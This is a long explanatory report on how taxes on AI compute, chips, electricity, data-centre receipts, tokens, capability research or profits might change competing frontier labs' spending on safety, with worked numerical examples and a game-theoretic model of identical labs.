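# How taxes on AI compute or capability research affect safety spending by competing developers

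## Why a tax on AI development might change safety spending

A tax on AI development is a charge on the resources that companies use to build artificial intelligence. The most important of these companies are labs, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which develop the most advanced ("frontier") models. Their main resource is compute, which means the chips, data centres and electricity they use to train, test and run models. A government could tax all of a lab's compute, whatever the lab uses it for (a compute levy), or only the compute and research that make models more capable (a capability levy).

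A tax on compute or capability research could raise or lower safety spending, the money or compute that a lab devotes to reducing the risk of harm from its models. Making capability work more expensive gives a lab some reason to shift towards safety. But safety work also uses chips, so a compute tax makes it more expensive too, and a lab that fears falling behind may cut safety spending before anything else.

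### What labs do with their compute

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) divides a frontier lab's compute among three uses. The first is serving customers, or inference, which means running models to answer questions, write code and do other paid work. The second is capability research, which trains stronger models and tests better ways of building them. Much of this research consists of experiments. At three companies that the research organisation Epoch AI examined, final training runs made up only a small share of spending on research compute. The third use is safety research, which aims to make the models less likely to cause harm.

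Safety research, capability research and serving customers all draw on the same chips. In the registration statement it filed in October 2026 before going public, Anthropic described its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Anthropic also wrote that its customers want more compute than it has. When the lab uses an hour of compute for safety research, it therefore gives up the revenue or experimental results that hour would have produced.

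A lab cannot quickly shrink this pool of chips. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and its contracts with Google and Amazon require it to pay a minimum whether or not it uses the chips. A contract with SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion, is easier to leave because Anthropic can cancel it on 90 days' notice from early 2027. In the first year or so of a tax, a lab would therefore probably reallocate chips it had already committed to pay for more than it would cut its total.

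### How much goes to safety

Research takes half or more of the compute at the labs for which figures exist. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and serving users. Gan puts OpenAI's research share at about three quarters in 2024 and Anthropic's at about 60 percent in 2025. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 suggest a higher share. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in that period, with at most 27 percent going to serving paying customers and at least 66 percent to training, research and internal use.

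None of these figures separates safety from capability. The best figure that does comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. In a sample week in July, about 6 percent of the company's research compute went to safety work, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*. For research that AI carried out, the share was 12 percent. If that week was typical, and research took about two thirds of all compute, then safety research got roughly 4 percent of the total.

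Head counts give a similar order of magnitude. For Mint's March 2026 column *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, the business intelligence firm Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. It found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, about 3 percent of their more than 11,000 employees. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic called the estimate too low but offered no numbers of their own. Anthropic, where Glass.ai counted 119 of the 373, said it spreads safety work across all its key teams.

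These measurements are poor. Anthropic's 6 percent is based on what Gan describes as best-effort labels for a single week. Compute also doesn't capture all of the effort, because some safety research depends more on people than on chips, as Anthropic itself cautions in Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Anthropic's prospectus describes safety work as "resource-intensive" but gives no spending figure for it, as Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* points out. Outsiders therefore rely on proxies. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used a language model to sort the titles of labs' publications into safety, capability and other.

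A harder problem is defining safety spending, because much work advances both safety and capability. Anthropic counted compute that advanced the two equally as capability. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would count any compute that improves capability at all as capability, even if it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, also favor a broad definition of capability work. They think no exact boundary is feasible, and they would rather misclassify some safety work as capability than let capability work pass as safety. A lab could therefore report quite different safety shares for the same week, depending on the definition it used. A government that introduced a tax would struggle to tell from such data whether safety spending had responded at all.

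Pledges to spend on safety are no easier to interpret than measurements of that spending. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured to date, over four years, to work on controlling AI far more capable than people. It disbanded the responsible team less than a year later, and one of the departing leaders wrote that "sometimes we were struggling for compute", according to *AI Security Tax Incentive*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Because the pledge covered only compute secured "to date", it was much smaller than the fifth of OpenAI's compute that people often remember. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold over 2024 and 2025, so a fifth of what the company had at the end of 2023 would have been little more than 1 percent of what it had two years later.

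### Why a lab may spend too little

The economic case for intervening rests on an externality, a cost that a decision imposes on people who had no part in it. A lab that gets ahead collects the revenue, but if one of its models causes a disaster, most of the loss falls on others, because the lab's owners can lose no more than the company is worth.

Suppose a disaster would cost the world $20 trillion and the lab is worth $1 trillion. A safety measure costs $3 billion and lowers the chance of disaster by 0.1 percentage points. This reduces the world's expected losses by $20 billion, but the owners' by only $1 billion. Owners who consider only their own money will turn the measure down, although it is worth almost seven times its price to the world.

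Insurance could narrow this gap if insurers charged reckless labs more. But Anthropic warns in its registration statement, quoted in The National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, that even "the insurance industry in the aggregate" may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Meanwhile, the value of companies like Anthropic depends on the spread of a technology that its own developers think could cause worldwide harm, a tension central to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

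The argument implies that developers spend too little on safety, but they still have reasons to spend something. Customers dislike unsafe products, and the people who run labs would suffer in a global disaster like everyone else. Anthropic reports having delayed releases so that safety measures could keep pace. Nobody has measured how large the shortfall is.

Economists usually recommend correcting an externality by taxing the harm. But a government can't tax a disaster before it happens, and after a large enough one there may be no company left to pay. A tax on compute or capability research applies to an input instead. This is less precise, because developers can use the same input to make a model more or less dangerous.

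### How rivals change the choice

A lab's decision also depends on what its competitors do. In an example with invented numbers, two labs, A and B, compete for a market worth 100, and each has 40 units of research compute. A "fast" lab puts all 40 into capability, and a "careful" lab puts 20 into capability and 20 into safety. Labs that make the same choice have equal chances of winning the market, while a fast lab has a 60 percent chance of beating a careful one. A disaster destroys the market for both labs. The chance of a disaster is 2 percent if both labs are careful, 6 percent if one is, and 10 percent if neither is. A lab's expected gain is 100 times its chance of winning times the chance that no disaster occurs. Each levy in the table is 0.5 per unit.

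| A's choice | B's choice | A's gain, no levy | A's gain, compute levy | A's gain, capability levy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 49.0 | 29.0 | 39.0 |
| Fast | Careful | 56.4 | 36.4 | 36.4 |
| Careful | Fast | 37.6 | 17.6 | 27.6 |
| Fast | Fast | 45.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |

Without a levy, A does better by being fast whether B is careful (56.4 against 49) or fast (45 against 37.6). Being fast is therefore A's best response in both cases, where a best response is the choice that serves a lab best given what its rivals do. B faces the same figures, so both labs are fast. This outcome is an equilibrium because neither lab gains by changing its choice alone. But both labs earn less than if both had been careful, and the chance of disaster is five times as high.

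The compute levy takes 20 from A however A divides its chips, so A's best response stays the same. The capability levy takes 20 from a fast lab but only 10 from a careful one. A now does better by being careful whichever choice B makes, and in the new equilibrium both labs are careful. A capability levy below 0.37 per unit would have left both labs fast. The example does not prove that a compute levy is useless, because it fixes how much compute each lab has. Labs that can buy less compute may respond to a compute levy too, and their safety may then rise or fall.

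Statements by and about Anthropic fit the assumption that a lab takes its rivals into account when it makes decisions. Anthropic wrote alongside its compute figures that it would expect them to shift if the industry coordinated on slowing down. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's close reading of the registration statement, concludes that the company will not slow down alone and expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to use AI to speed up its own research. Such statements are weak evidence of what a lab would do under a tax, since blaming competitors is convenient.

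### What counts as more safety

To say that a tax "improves safety" can mean that labs spend more on safety in total, that safety takes a larger share of their spending, or that the risk of disaster falls. A tax may do some of these and not others.

Suppose a lab spends 90 on capability and 10 on safety, and a tax leads it to spend 50 and 8. Safety spending has fallen by a fifth, while its share of the total has risen from 10 to about 14 percent. Whether the risk has fallen depends on how much safety work the weaker model needs, which neither figure measures. Suppose instead that compute becomes cheap and the lab spends 180 and 20. Safety spending has doubled and its share is still 10 percent. If a model built with twice the capability spending takes three times the work to make safe, the risk is higher than before.

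Risk depends on the safety level, or how unlikely a disaster is given both safety spending and the AI model's capability. The safety-performance tradeoff links the two, since it describes how much harder an AI model becomes to make safe as its performance rises. In Gan's model, a slower lab has longer to learn about safety before each advance, but it is also exposed for longer to the dangers of each capability level it reaches. A tax that slows research could therefore lower risk even as safety spending falls, or, in less favourable conditions, raise risk even as safety's share of spending grows.

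*Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary by Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager of their 2023 paper, uses "safety tax" to mean the performance a developer gives up when it spends on safety instead, not a government charge. For example, OpenAI said in August 2026 that its new safety monitoring required about 20 percent more compute, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. A levy can increase this kind of safety tax. If monitoring adds $20 million to a job that needs $100 million of compute, a 10 percent compute levy raises the cost of monitoring to $22 million. A capability levy that exempted monitoring would leave it at $20 million.

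The effect of a tax on safety spending depends heavily on what the government taxes, so any prediction has to start with the tax base. The simplest case to consider next is a set of identical labs, where the main unknown is the tradeoff between safety and performance. The pressure on each lab also depends on the number of competitors, the size of the prize for being first, and whether labs compete on quantity or price. Real labs also have different costs, and some operate where the tax doesn't apply. One can judge whether to tie the tax to safety work, through exemptions or credits, and whether the reduction in risk is worth the cost to everyone else, only after working out how labs would respond.

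## Choosing what to tax

The tax base is what a government measures to work out how much someone owes. For AI developers, it could be arithmetic operations, chips, electricity, data centre revenue, the text that models produce, research spending, profits or company shares. According to Faivre and Cen (2026) in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, a tax meant to change behaviour needs a base that closely tracks the harm, that officials can verify from records, and that the taxpayer can reduce. A tax meant to improve safety should also fall more heavily on capability work than on safety work.

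Hardly any current proposals have that aim. American politicians mostly want to raise revenue, hold down power bills or pay for jobs. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, complain that people began debating which tax to adopt before anyone had settled what a tax was for. The proposals are still useful test cases, because a tax on a lab's inputs changes the cost of safety work whether or not its sponsor intended that.

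### How a tax changes relative costs

Capability work and safety work both need compute and staff, but not necessarily in the same proportions. Let *a* be the share of compute in the cost of a capability project and *b* its share in the cost of a safety project. If a levy raises the price of compute by a fraction *t* and wages stay the same, the cost of capability work relative to safety work changes by the factor

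(1 + *ta*) / (1 + *tb*).

Suppose compute makes up 80 percent of the cost of capability work and 50 percent of the cost of safety work. These shares are invented. A levy that adds 10 percent to the price of all compute raises the cost of capability work by 8 percent and of safety work by 5 percent, so capability work becomes about 2.9 percent more expensive relative to safety work. If the same levy applies only to compute used for capability work, the cost of safety work doesn't change, and capability work becomes 8 percent more expensive relative to it.

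A compute levy therefore favours safety only if *b* is smaller than *a*. Anthropic's remark that some safety research depends more on people than on chips supports that assumption. Monitoring a model in use, however, consists largely of running other models. If compute is 90 percent of its cost, the factor falls to 0.99 and the levy makes safety work slightly more expensive relative to capability work. As AI replaces staff in safety research, *b* will move closer to *a*.

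### Chips and electricity

A tax on chips is easy to calculate because buyers have invoices. The data-centre owner pays the tax directly, and a lab that rents chips pays indirectly through the rent. Neither amount depends on what the chips are used for, so the tax also raises the cost of safety research. Alberta, Canada, has chosen a 2 percent levy on data-centre hardware. It comes with a credit against provincial corporate tax, which makes the burden differ between companies.

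American proposals work mainly by withdrawing a tax break. Under bonus depreciation, companies can deduct the full cost of new equipment from their taxable profit in the first year. Senator Mark Warner's bill, the *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026*, would end this for AI data centres. If a company that buys $100 of chips had to spread the deduction evenly over five years, starting at once, the deduction would lose about 14 percent of its present value at a discount rate of 8 percent a year. With corporate tax at 21 percent, that would cost the company $2.89, equivalent to a hardware tax of roughly 3 percent. A company with no taxable profit would lose less.

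Warner introduced the bill in July 2026, and it had not become law by December. According to the law firm Akin's briefing *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026), it would raise an estimated $29.9 billion over ten years. The largest cloud companies are spending about $700 billion on data centres in 2026 alone. Owners could keep the deduction by meeting a green-building standard, regardless of what their chips compute. They could also keep old chips for longer or install new ones abroad.

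Electricity is metered, and a tax on it covers training, experiments and serving customers, as Faivre and Cen point out. But it is hard to tell AI apart from other computing in the same building. In June 2026 Virginia's legislators approved a surtax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour on all electricity that data centres use, whether for AI or not, including power they generate themselves, according to TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites the Tax Bargain for AI Data Centers* (2026). The surtax runs for two years and can raise at most $600 million a year. The state kept a sales-tax exemption for data-centre equipment that costs it roughly three times as much, so the overall package still subsidises compute.

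Virginia's rate is also low relative to the cost of compute. For a chip that draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, and rents for $3 an hour (round figures for illustration), the surtax adds 1.65 cents an hour, or 0.55 percent. With the compute shares used above, capability work becomes less than 0.2 percent more expensive relative to safety work. If the industry's consumption reached about 54.5 billion kilowatt-hours a year, the surtax would hit its ceiling, and further use would not increase the total tax.

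Two federal proposals would tax data centres' energy use. Representative Andrea Salinas's bill, introduced in August, would charge data centres with more than 1 megawatt of capacity 1 cent per kilowatt-hour (Leddy, *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*). Salinas would spend the proceeds on housing, public lands and infrastructure. Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for an excise under which "the bigger the data center, the more they pay" (Jacobs, *Elizabeth Warren wants to tax AI data centers as power bills climb*). She wants to offset household power bills and spread the gains from AI. By December she had also joined Wyden in releasing his draft tax on data-centre receipts.

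An operator can lower its electricity tax bill by buying more efficient chips. That may well suit a sponsor who cares about the grid, but it does less for safety, because the lab then gets more computation, and possibly a more capable model, from each taxed kilowatt-hour.

### Data-centre receipts

Senator Ron Wyden, who will chair the Senate Finance Committee from 2027, has the most developed federal plan. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) described it in August as a tax on the gross receipts of US data centres at a "low single-digit rate". The operator, meaning the company that runs the centre and can sell its services, would owe the tax. The draft legislation that followed leaves the rate "to be determined" but makes it higher for centres that hyperscalers use, according to Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy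 In The 120th Congress* (2026). Senator Ruben Gallego has proposed 10 percent, so far only in a white paper.

A plain tax on receipts would miss a company that trains models in its own data centre, because it sells nothing and so has no receipts to tax. To cover this case, the staff propose a "deemed minimum" for the largest operators. Officials would add up part of the cost of the buildings and equipment, yearly bills such as rent, wages and electricity, and a profit markup. The operator would pay tax on that sum or on its actual receipts, whichever was greater. The same rule would cover any centre that sold more than half its services to a customer spending at least $2 billion a year on them.

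If a lab's own data centre costs $5 billion a year by this method and the markup is 10 percent, its deemed receipts are $5.5 billion. A 3 percent tax then comes to $165 million, whether the lab spent the year training a new model or testing an old one for dangerous behaviour. A receipts tax with the deemed minimum is therefore a compute levy. If operators passed on the whole tax, Gallego's 10 percent rate would raise the price of compute by 11.1 percent, since an operator must charge $111.10 to keep $100. With the shares given earlier, capability work would become 3.2 percent more expensive relative to safety work, or 0.9 percent at a 3 percent rate.

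Operators might not pass the whole tax on to customers. While compute is scarce, they may already be charging as much as customers will pay, and long contracts fix some prices. But their margins limit how much of the tax they can absorb. An operator that earned $5 of profit on $100 of receipts would lose 60 percent of that profit by absorbing a 3 percent tax on receipts, before any corporate tax. The Cato Institute's *Senator Wyden's Data Center Tax Bill Mistakes REITs for an AI Subsidy* warns that total taxes could exceed 100 percent of a data centre's profits in some parts of the country. Over a few years, I expect such a tax to lead to higher prices, fewer new data centres, or both.

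None of these proposals is law. Mayer Brown thinks Congress is unlikely to pass these taxes as stand-alone bills but could include them in the larger budget and infrastructure laws due in 2027. Akin expects withdrawing tax breaks to be easier than passing the new excise.

### Computation or tokens

A government could instead tax the computation itself, charging the lab or its cloud provider for each operation. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single step of arithmetic. Taxing every FLOP is the purest compute levy. Taxing only training runs comes closer to a capability levy, but it misses the experiments that make up much of capability research.

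A tax on all training would also apply to some safety work. Labs do part of that work by training a finished model further, for example to refuse dangerous requests. Faivre and Cen warn that such a tax could discourage this beneficial training. A size threshold would exempt small runs, but Faivre and Cen think such thresholds are brittle and encourage companies to restructure to stay below them. A lab might split one run into several, or train a smaller model and let it compute for longer when answering.

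The main alternative to taxing FLOP is taxing tokens, the small units of text that language models read and write. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a percentage surcharge on the tokens that AI companies sell to final consumers. They concede that FLOP may be easier to audit but object that it is an unstable measure of economic value. If a company halves the computation needed to produce 1,000 tokens, those tokens displace just as much human work, but the FLOP tax on them halves while the token tax stays the same.

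That argument fits their purpose of replacing the revenue that governments lose when AI displaces workers. The choice looks different for safety, because a tax on tokens sold does not apply to training at all. FLOP is also a flawed measure of risk, though, since a lab that learns to train an equally dangerous model with half the computation halves its FLOP tax.

A token tax may even shift chips from serving customers to research, which is mostly capability work. Suppose an hour on a chip earns a lab $10 from customers. A 10 percent token tax leaves the lab $9, so it gives up $1 less when it uses that hour for research instead. If its stock of chips is fixed, the lab then has a reason to move some of them to research. But the tax also lowers the revenue that pays for research and the value of having the best model. Nobody has estimated which effect is larger.

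Tokens are also harder to count than they look. AI companies already track usage to bill their customers, as Representative Greg Casar notes in The American Prospect, but Irwin and colleagues describe how a company could cheat by splitting the same text into fewer tokens, substituting a cheaper model, or leaving out reasoning tokens that the customer never sees. They suggest that cloud providers check the counts from outside. If that fails, officials would charge a standard amount for each type of model, and as a last resort auditors would inspect the model's inner workings. The first two methods still need research, so for now only the most intrusive one would work. A business that runs a freely downloadable model on its own machines has no cloud provider to check its counts.

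Rep. Greg Casar's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), which went to House committees in August, addresses some of this. It would tax companies on the value of the tokens they sell or on their AI revenue, whichever is higher. One of the bill's backers said in an interview excerpted on TaxProf Blog that this stops companies from avoiding the tax by redefining a token. A company that used a downloadable model to cut its workforce costs would pay the tax itself, according to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from Casar's office. The rate would rise with unemployment, and the money would fund jobs.

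Economists who care mainly about revenue would move a tax even further from capability research. In a Brookings working paper, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) favour something close to the opposite of a capability levy. They prefer to tax AI services when consumers buy them, and recommend that any compute tax exempt AI development.

### Capability research

A levy on capability research spending offers the best incentives in theory, because the lab pays it and safety work is exempt. It is also the hardest to measure, and its effect depends on where officials draw the disputed line between capability research and safety work.

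Suppose a lab spends $10 billion on research compute, 6 percent of it on safety. A 10 percent levy on capability compute would cost the lab $940 million. If it relabeled a tenth of its capability work as safety, it would save $94 million, and its reported safety share would rise from 6 to 15.4 percent. A government that judged the levy by reported safety spending would count this as a success, even though the lab's research had not changed.

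Tax officials have some practice in judging research claims. The United States gives companies a credit for research spending, and in October 2026 members of both parties asked the Treasury to look into reports that companies had claimed the credit for the cost of developing data centres, according to Akin. But the credit does not distinguish safety research from capability research, and it rewards companies for classifying more of their work as research, whereas a capability levy would reward them for classifying less of it as capability research.

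Wyden's draft would deny this credit to data centres. If a lab's research compute had benefited from the credit, losing it would make experiments more expensive without changing the cost of serving customers. Safety experiments would lose the credit too, so the change would not favour safety. It could lead labs to move chips from research to serving customers, the opposite of what a token tax might do.

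### Profits and shares

Senator Bernie Sanders would tax ownership. His bill, introduced in June 2026 and still a proposal, would impose a one-time 50 percent tax that the largest AI companies would pay in their own stock, according to Thomson Reuters' *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity*. The shares could go into a public fund that makes yearly payments to Americans. Existing shareholders would bear the cost because their stakes would shrink. Officials would not have to value private companies, since the tax is paid in stock. A company might still restructure to fall outside the bill's definition of who must pay.

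Such a tax does little to change the balance between capability and safety. A lab that maximizes profit would choose the same spending if its owners kept only half of that profit. In the earlier example, a safety measure cost a lab $3 billion and saved its owners $1 billion in expected losses. With half the company in public hands, the original owners would bear $1.5 billion of the cost and receive $0.5 billion of the benefit, so they would still reject the measure. The result could differ if the government had voting shares and used them to demand more safety. If investors expected the government to repeat the tax, they would also be less willing to fund labs.

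Ordinary profit taxes work in much the same way when companies can deduct their costs in full. Faivre and Cen suggest taxing unusually high profits as one response to the dangers of very large models, because these taxes reach the companies that gain most, though they acknowledge that such taxes do not put a price on any particular harm. Profits are a familiar tax base with established auditors, but a diversified company can move them between subsidiaries and countries, and a lab that reinvests everything may report none.

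### Objections to taxing compute

*Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argues that a compute tax would slow productivity growth, push investment abroad, do little to protect government revenue, and address mass unemployment that AI is unlikely to cause. ITIF calculates that labour's share of national income, now about 57 percent, would have to fall by 5 percentage points in a single year before tax receipts declined. That share has fallen by about 0.1 percent a year over the past 73 years.

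The points about revenue and unemployment may be right, but they aren't objections to a tax meant to reduce the risk of disaster. The productivity argument still applies, because a compute levy makes AI more expensive for everyone who uses it, including the drug developers, weather forecasters and fraud investigators ITIF mentions. A defender of the tax has to show that the reduction in risk is worth the added expense, or choose a narrower tax base.

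Relocation is also a serious worry, and ITIF names Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates as alternatives to the United States. Wyden's staff reply that demand is strong enough for companies to keep building in the United States. According to AP's *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*, President Trump has threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build AI data centres abroad, without giving details.

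*A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer*, from the libertarian Reason Foundation, also argues that computing is not a vice like smoking, and that it is too early to redesign the tax system around a future nobody can predict. If a change becomes necessary, its author would rather tax final consumption or reform profit taxes. He cites *The future of tax policy*, in which Korinek and Lockwood compare a compute tax to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution". Korinek discloses an unpaid seat on an Anthropic advisory council and says the company had no input.

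The steel comparison rests on the standard economic result that a government seeking revenue should avoid taxing the inputs businesses use to produce other things. The result assumes that those inputs harm nobody else. If they do cause harm, a tax can improve matters, and Korinek and Lockwood accept in their working paper that taxes on compute or tokens could steer technology away from replacing workers. The same reasoning could apply to safety, but it supports a tax on dangerous uses of compute much more than a tax on all compute, and the dangerous uses are the hardest for officials to measure.

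The table sorts the tax bases by how they would affect a lab. "Neither" means the tax does not directly raise the cost of research compute.

| Acts as | Tax base | Example, December 2026 | Does safety research pay? | Ease of measurement | Main way to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute levy | All FLOP | None of the proposals above | Yes | Fair, through cloud providers' records | Compute abroad; more efficient methods |
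| Compute levy | Chips | Alberta's 2% levy; Warner's bill (similar effect) | Yes | Good | Keep old chips; install new ones abroad |
| Compute levy | Electricity | Virginia (approved); Salinas's bill; Warren's proposal | Yes | Good, except for separating AI from other uses | More efficient chips; relocation |
| Compute levy | Data-centre receipts with a deemed minimum | Wyden's draft; Gallego's white paper uses receipts at 10% | Yes | Fair | Relocation; complex ownership |
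| Partial capability levy | FLOP in large training runs | None of the proposals above | Only safety training within those runs | Fair | Split runs; shift computation to answering |
| Capability levy | Capability research spending | None of the proposals above | No | Poor | Relabel capability work as safety |
| Neither | Tokens sold | Casar's bill | No | Fair for sales, poor for hidden tokens | Run models in-house; misreport tokens |
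| Neither | Profits or shares | Sanders's bill | No | Good for shares, fair for profits | Restructure; move profits abroad |

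## Predicting how identical labs respond

A lab that pays a levy can buy less compute, move compute between capability and safety, or do both, while its rivals make the same adjustments. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models how these choices combine. Identical labs are the easiest case to start with because a levy can't help one of them overtake another, so any change in risk comes from how much compute they buy and how they divide it. The paper also covers unequal labs, for which the results are less clear-cut.

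### The model

Each lab buys compute at a price *r* per unit and divides it between capability work (*x*) and safety work (*z*). All labs choose once, at the same time. Capability compute produces performance, *p*:

*p* = *B* · *x*^β

*B* measures how productive the lab's capability work is. The exponent β is an elasticity, so if *x* rises by 1 percent, performance rises by about β percent. With β = 0.5, a lab has to quadruple its capability compute to double its performance. Jensen and colleagues chose a power law because experiments with neural networks tend to produce power laws. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the relationship between compute and performance has held across six orders of magnitude of model size, though it may not hold beyond the range developers have tried.

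Safety, *s*, depends on both uses of compute:

*s* = *A* · *z*^α / *p*^θ

Here *s* is the odds that the lab does not cause a disaster, so odds of 9 mean a 90 percent chance of safety. *A* measures how productive safety work is, and α is the percentage by which the odds improve when safety compute rises by 1 percent. The exponent θ (theta) sets the strength of the safety-performance tradeoff. If performance rises by 1 percent and safety compute stays the same, the odds fall by about θ percent. Stronger models are no harder to make safe when θ is zero and are easier when it is negative, which could happen where customers reject unsafe products, as they might with driverless cars.

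The labs compete for a prize worth 1. A lab's chance of winning, *q*, is its share of total performance, so two equal labs each have a chance of one half. If any lab causes a disaster, nobody receives the prize and every lab loses *d*. In the main version of the model, the labs' risks are independent, so the chance that no disaster occurs, σ (sigma), is the product of each lab's chance of avoiding one. If two labs each have safety odds of 9 to 1, σ is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent.

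Each lab maximizes its expected payoff:

*u* = σ*q* − (1 − σ)*d* − *r*(*x* + *z*)

The three terms are the expected prize, the expected loss from a disaster and the compute bill. *d* counts only the lab's own loss, so the harm a disaster does to others is an externality in the model. In an alternative version, only the winner of the contest can cause a disaster, which represents a case where the danger comes from the one system that everybody ends up using.

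### When dearer compute makes labs safer

For identical labs, Jensen and colleagues found that a higher compute price makes a safe outcome more likely if and only if

θ > α/β.

Substituting the formula for performance into the formula for safety gives odds equal to a constant times *z*^α / *x*^(θβ). If a lab multiplies both uses of compute by the same factor *c*, its odds change by the factor *c*^(α − θβ). For example, if α = β = 0.5 and θ = 1.5, a lab that doubles both uses multiplies its odds by 2^(−0.25), or 0.84, so it becomes less safe even though it has doubled its safety compute. If θ = 0.5 instead, the same doubling multiplies the odds by 1.19. More expensive compute has the opposite effect because labs buy less for both uses, so it improves safety when θ = 1.5 and harms it when θ = 0.5.

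The three exponents in the condition combine into one number that researchers could measure, *k* = θβ/α. If a lab increases its capability compute by 1 percent, it must increase its safety compute by *k* percent to keep the same odds. The rule holds exactly when *k* is above 1, that is, when keeping a model safe takes a growing share of compute as the model improves. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, by the same researchers, describes the result in similar terms, as a new way of expressing the idea that slowing AI development may improve safety. But the researchers don't think changing compute prices alone is an especially promising policy.

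The researchers checked the rule numerically but did not prove it. For each of a finite set of parameter values, they found the equilibrium by repeatedly computing every lab's best response to the others until the choices stopped changing. The rule held at all the values they tried, under both versions of disaster risk. They call such findings robust observations about the model, not strict mathematical results. One sentence in the paper's introduction appears to reverse the condition, but the formal claim, the scaling argument and the plotted example all agree with θ > α/β.

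The model leaves out several features of real labs. Compute is the only input, so staff don't appear. The prize has a fixed size, labs can't enter or leave the contest, and nobody learns anything over time. A lab can also buy any amount of compute at the going price, which is unrealistic when chips are scarce.

### A compute levy and a capability levy compared

Jensen and colleagues gave both uses of compute the same price, so their result covers a compute levy only. A capability levy needs two prices: *w* for capability compute and *v* for safety compute. At a lab's best response, a small increase in either use must bring in exactly what it costs. Differentiating the payoff gives one first-order condition for each use:

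Safety: (*q* + *d*) · σα / (1 + *s*) = *v* · *z*

Capability: σβ · [*q*(1 − *q*) − θ(*q* + *d*) / (1 + *s*)] = *w* · *x*

The left side of each line is the gain from a small percentage increase in that use of compute, and the right side is the cost. More safety compute makes the lab more likely to survive to collect the prize and avoid the loss *d*. More capability compute raises the lab's chance of winning, but the last term subtracts the extra disaster risk that comes with a stronger model.

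Take two labs with α = β = 0.5, θ = 1, *A*/*B* = 10, a disaster cost of 1 and a compute price of 1. Because the labs are identical, *q* is one half and the conditions become

0.75σ / (1 + *s*) = *v* · *z*

σ · [0.125 − 0.75 / (1 + *s*)] = *w* · *x*.

With these exponents the odds are *s* = 10√(*z*/*x*), so *z*/*x* equals *s*²/100. Dividing the safety condition by the capability condition and substituting leaves a single equation:

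*s*²(*s* − 5) = 600 · *w*/*v*

Without a levy, *w*/*v* is 1 and the solution is *s* = 10.47. Each lab then has an 8.7 percent chance of causing a disaster, and the chance that at least one of them does is 16.7 percent. A compute levy at any rate multiplies *w* and *v* by the same factor, so *s* doesn't change. A 100 percent capability levy doubles *w* alone, which raises *s* to 12.58.

| Per lab, unless stated | No levy | 100% compute levy | 100% capability levy |
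|---|---|---|---|
| Capability compute | 0.0497 | 0.0248 | 0.0299 |
| Safety compute | 0.0545 | 0.0272 | 0.0474 |
| Safety's share of compute | 52% | 52% | 61% |
| Odds of causing no disaster | 10.5 | 10.5 | 12.6 |
| Chance of disaster, both labs together | 16.7% | 16.7% | 14.2% |

Compute is measured as a fraction of the prize's value. If the prize were worth $100 billion, then before the levy each lab would spend about $5.4 billion on safety compute and $5 billion on capability compute.

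The compute levy halves safety compute but leaves the risk unchanged, because the labs build weaker models that need only half as much safety compute to keep the risk the same. This result depends on θ being equal to α/β. The capability levy cuts capability compute by 40 percent and safety compute by 13 percent, but it lowers the risk by 2.5 percentage points.

Labs reduce safety compute even though the government has not taxed it. The levy makes models weaker and so easier to keep safe, which raises *s*. As *s* rises, the gain on the left side of the safety condition shrinks, because a lab that is already fairly safe has less risk left to remove. Labs therefore spend less on safety, but the cut is too small to undo the improvement. Because safety improves while safety spending falls, spending is a misleading measure of whether this levy works.

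The next table repeats the comparison for three values of θ, with *A* = 10 and *B* = 1. The risk levels depend on the units of performance, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| θ | Risk, no levy | Risk, 100% compute levy | Risk, 100% capability levy | Safety compute, compute levy | Safety compute, capability levy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 26.9% | 29.3% | 24.5% | −47% | −6% |
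| 1.0 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 14.2% | −50% | −13% |
| 1.5 | 10.9% | 10.1% | 8.6% | −53% | −19% |

As the rule predicts, the compute levy raises risk when θ is below 1 and lowers it when θ is above 1. The first-order conditions suggest why. If both prices double and each lab halves both uses of compute, both conditions still hold as long as *s* stays the same. But *s* changes by a factor of 2^(θβ − α), unless θβ equals α. The labs then rebalance, which in these examples reduces the change but doesn't reverse it.

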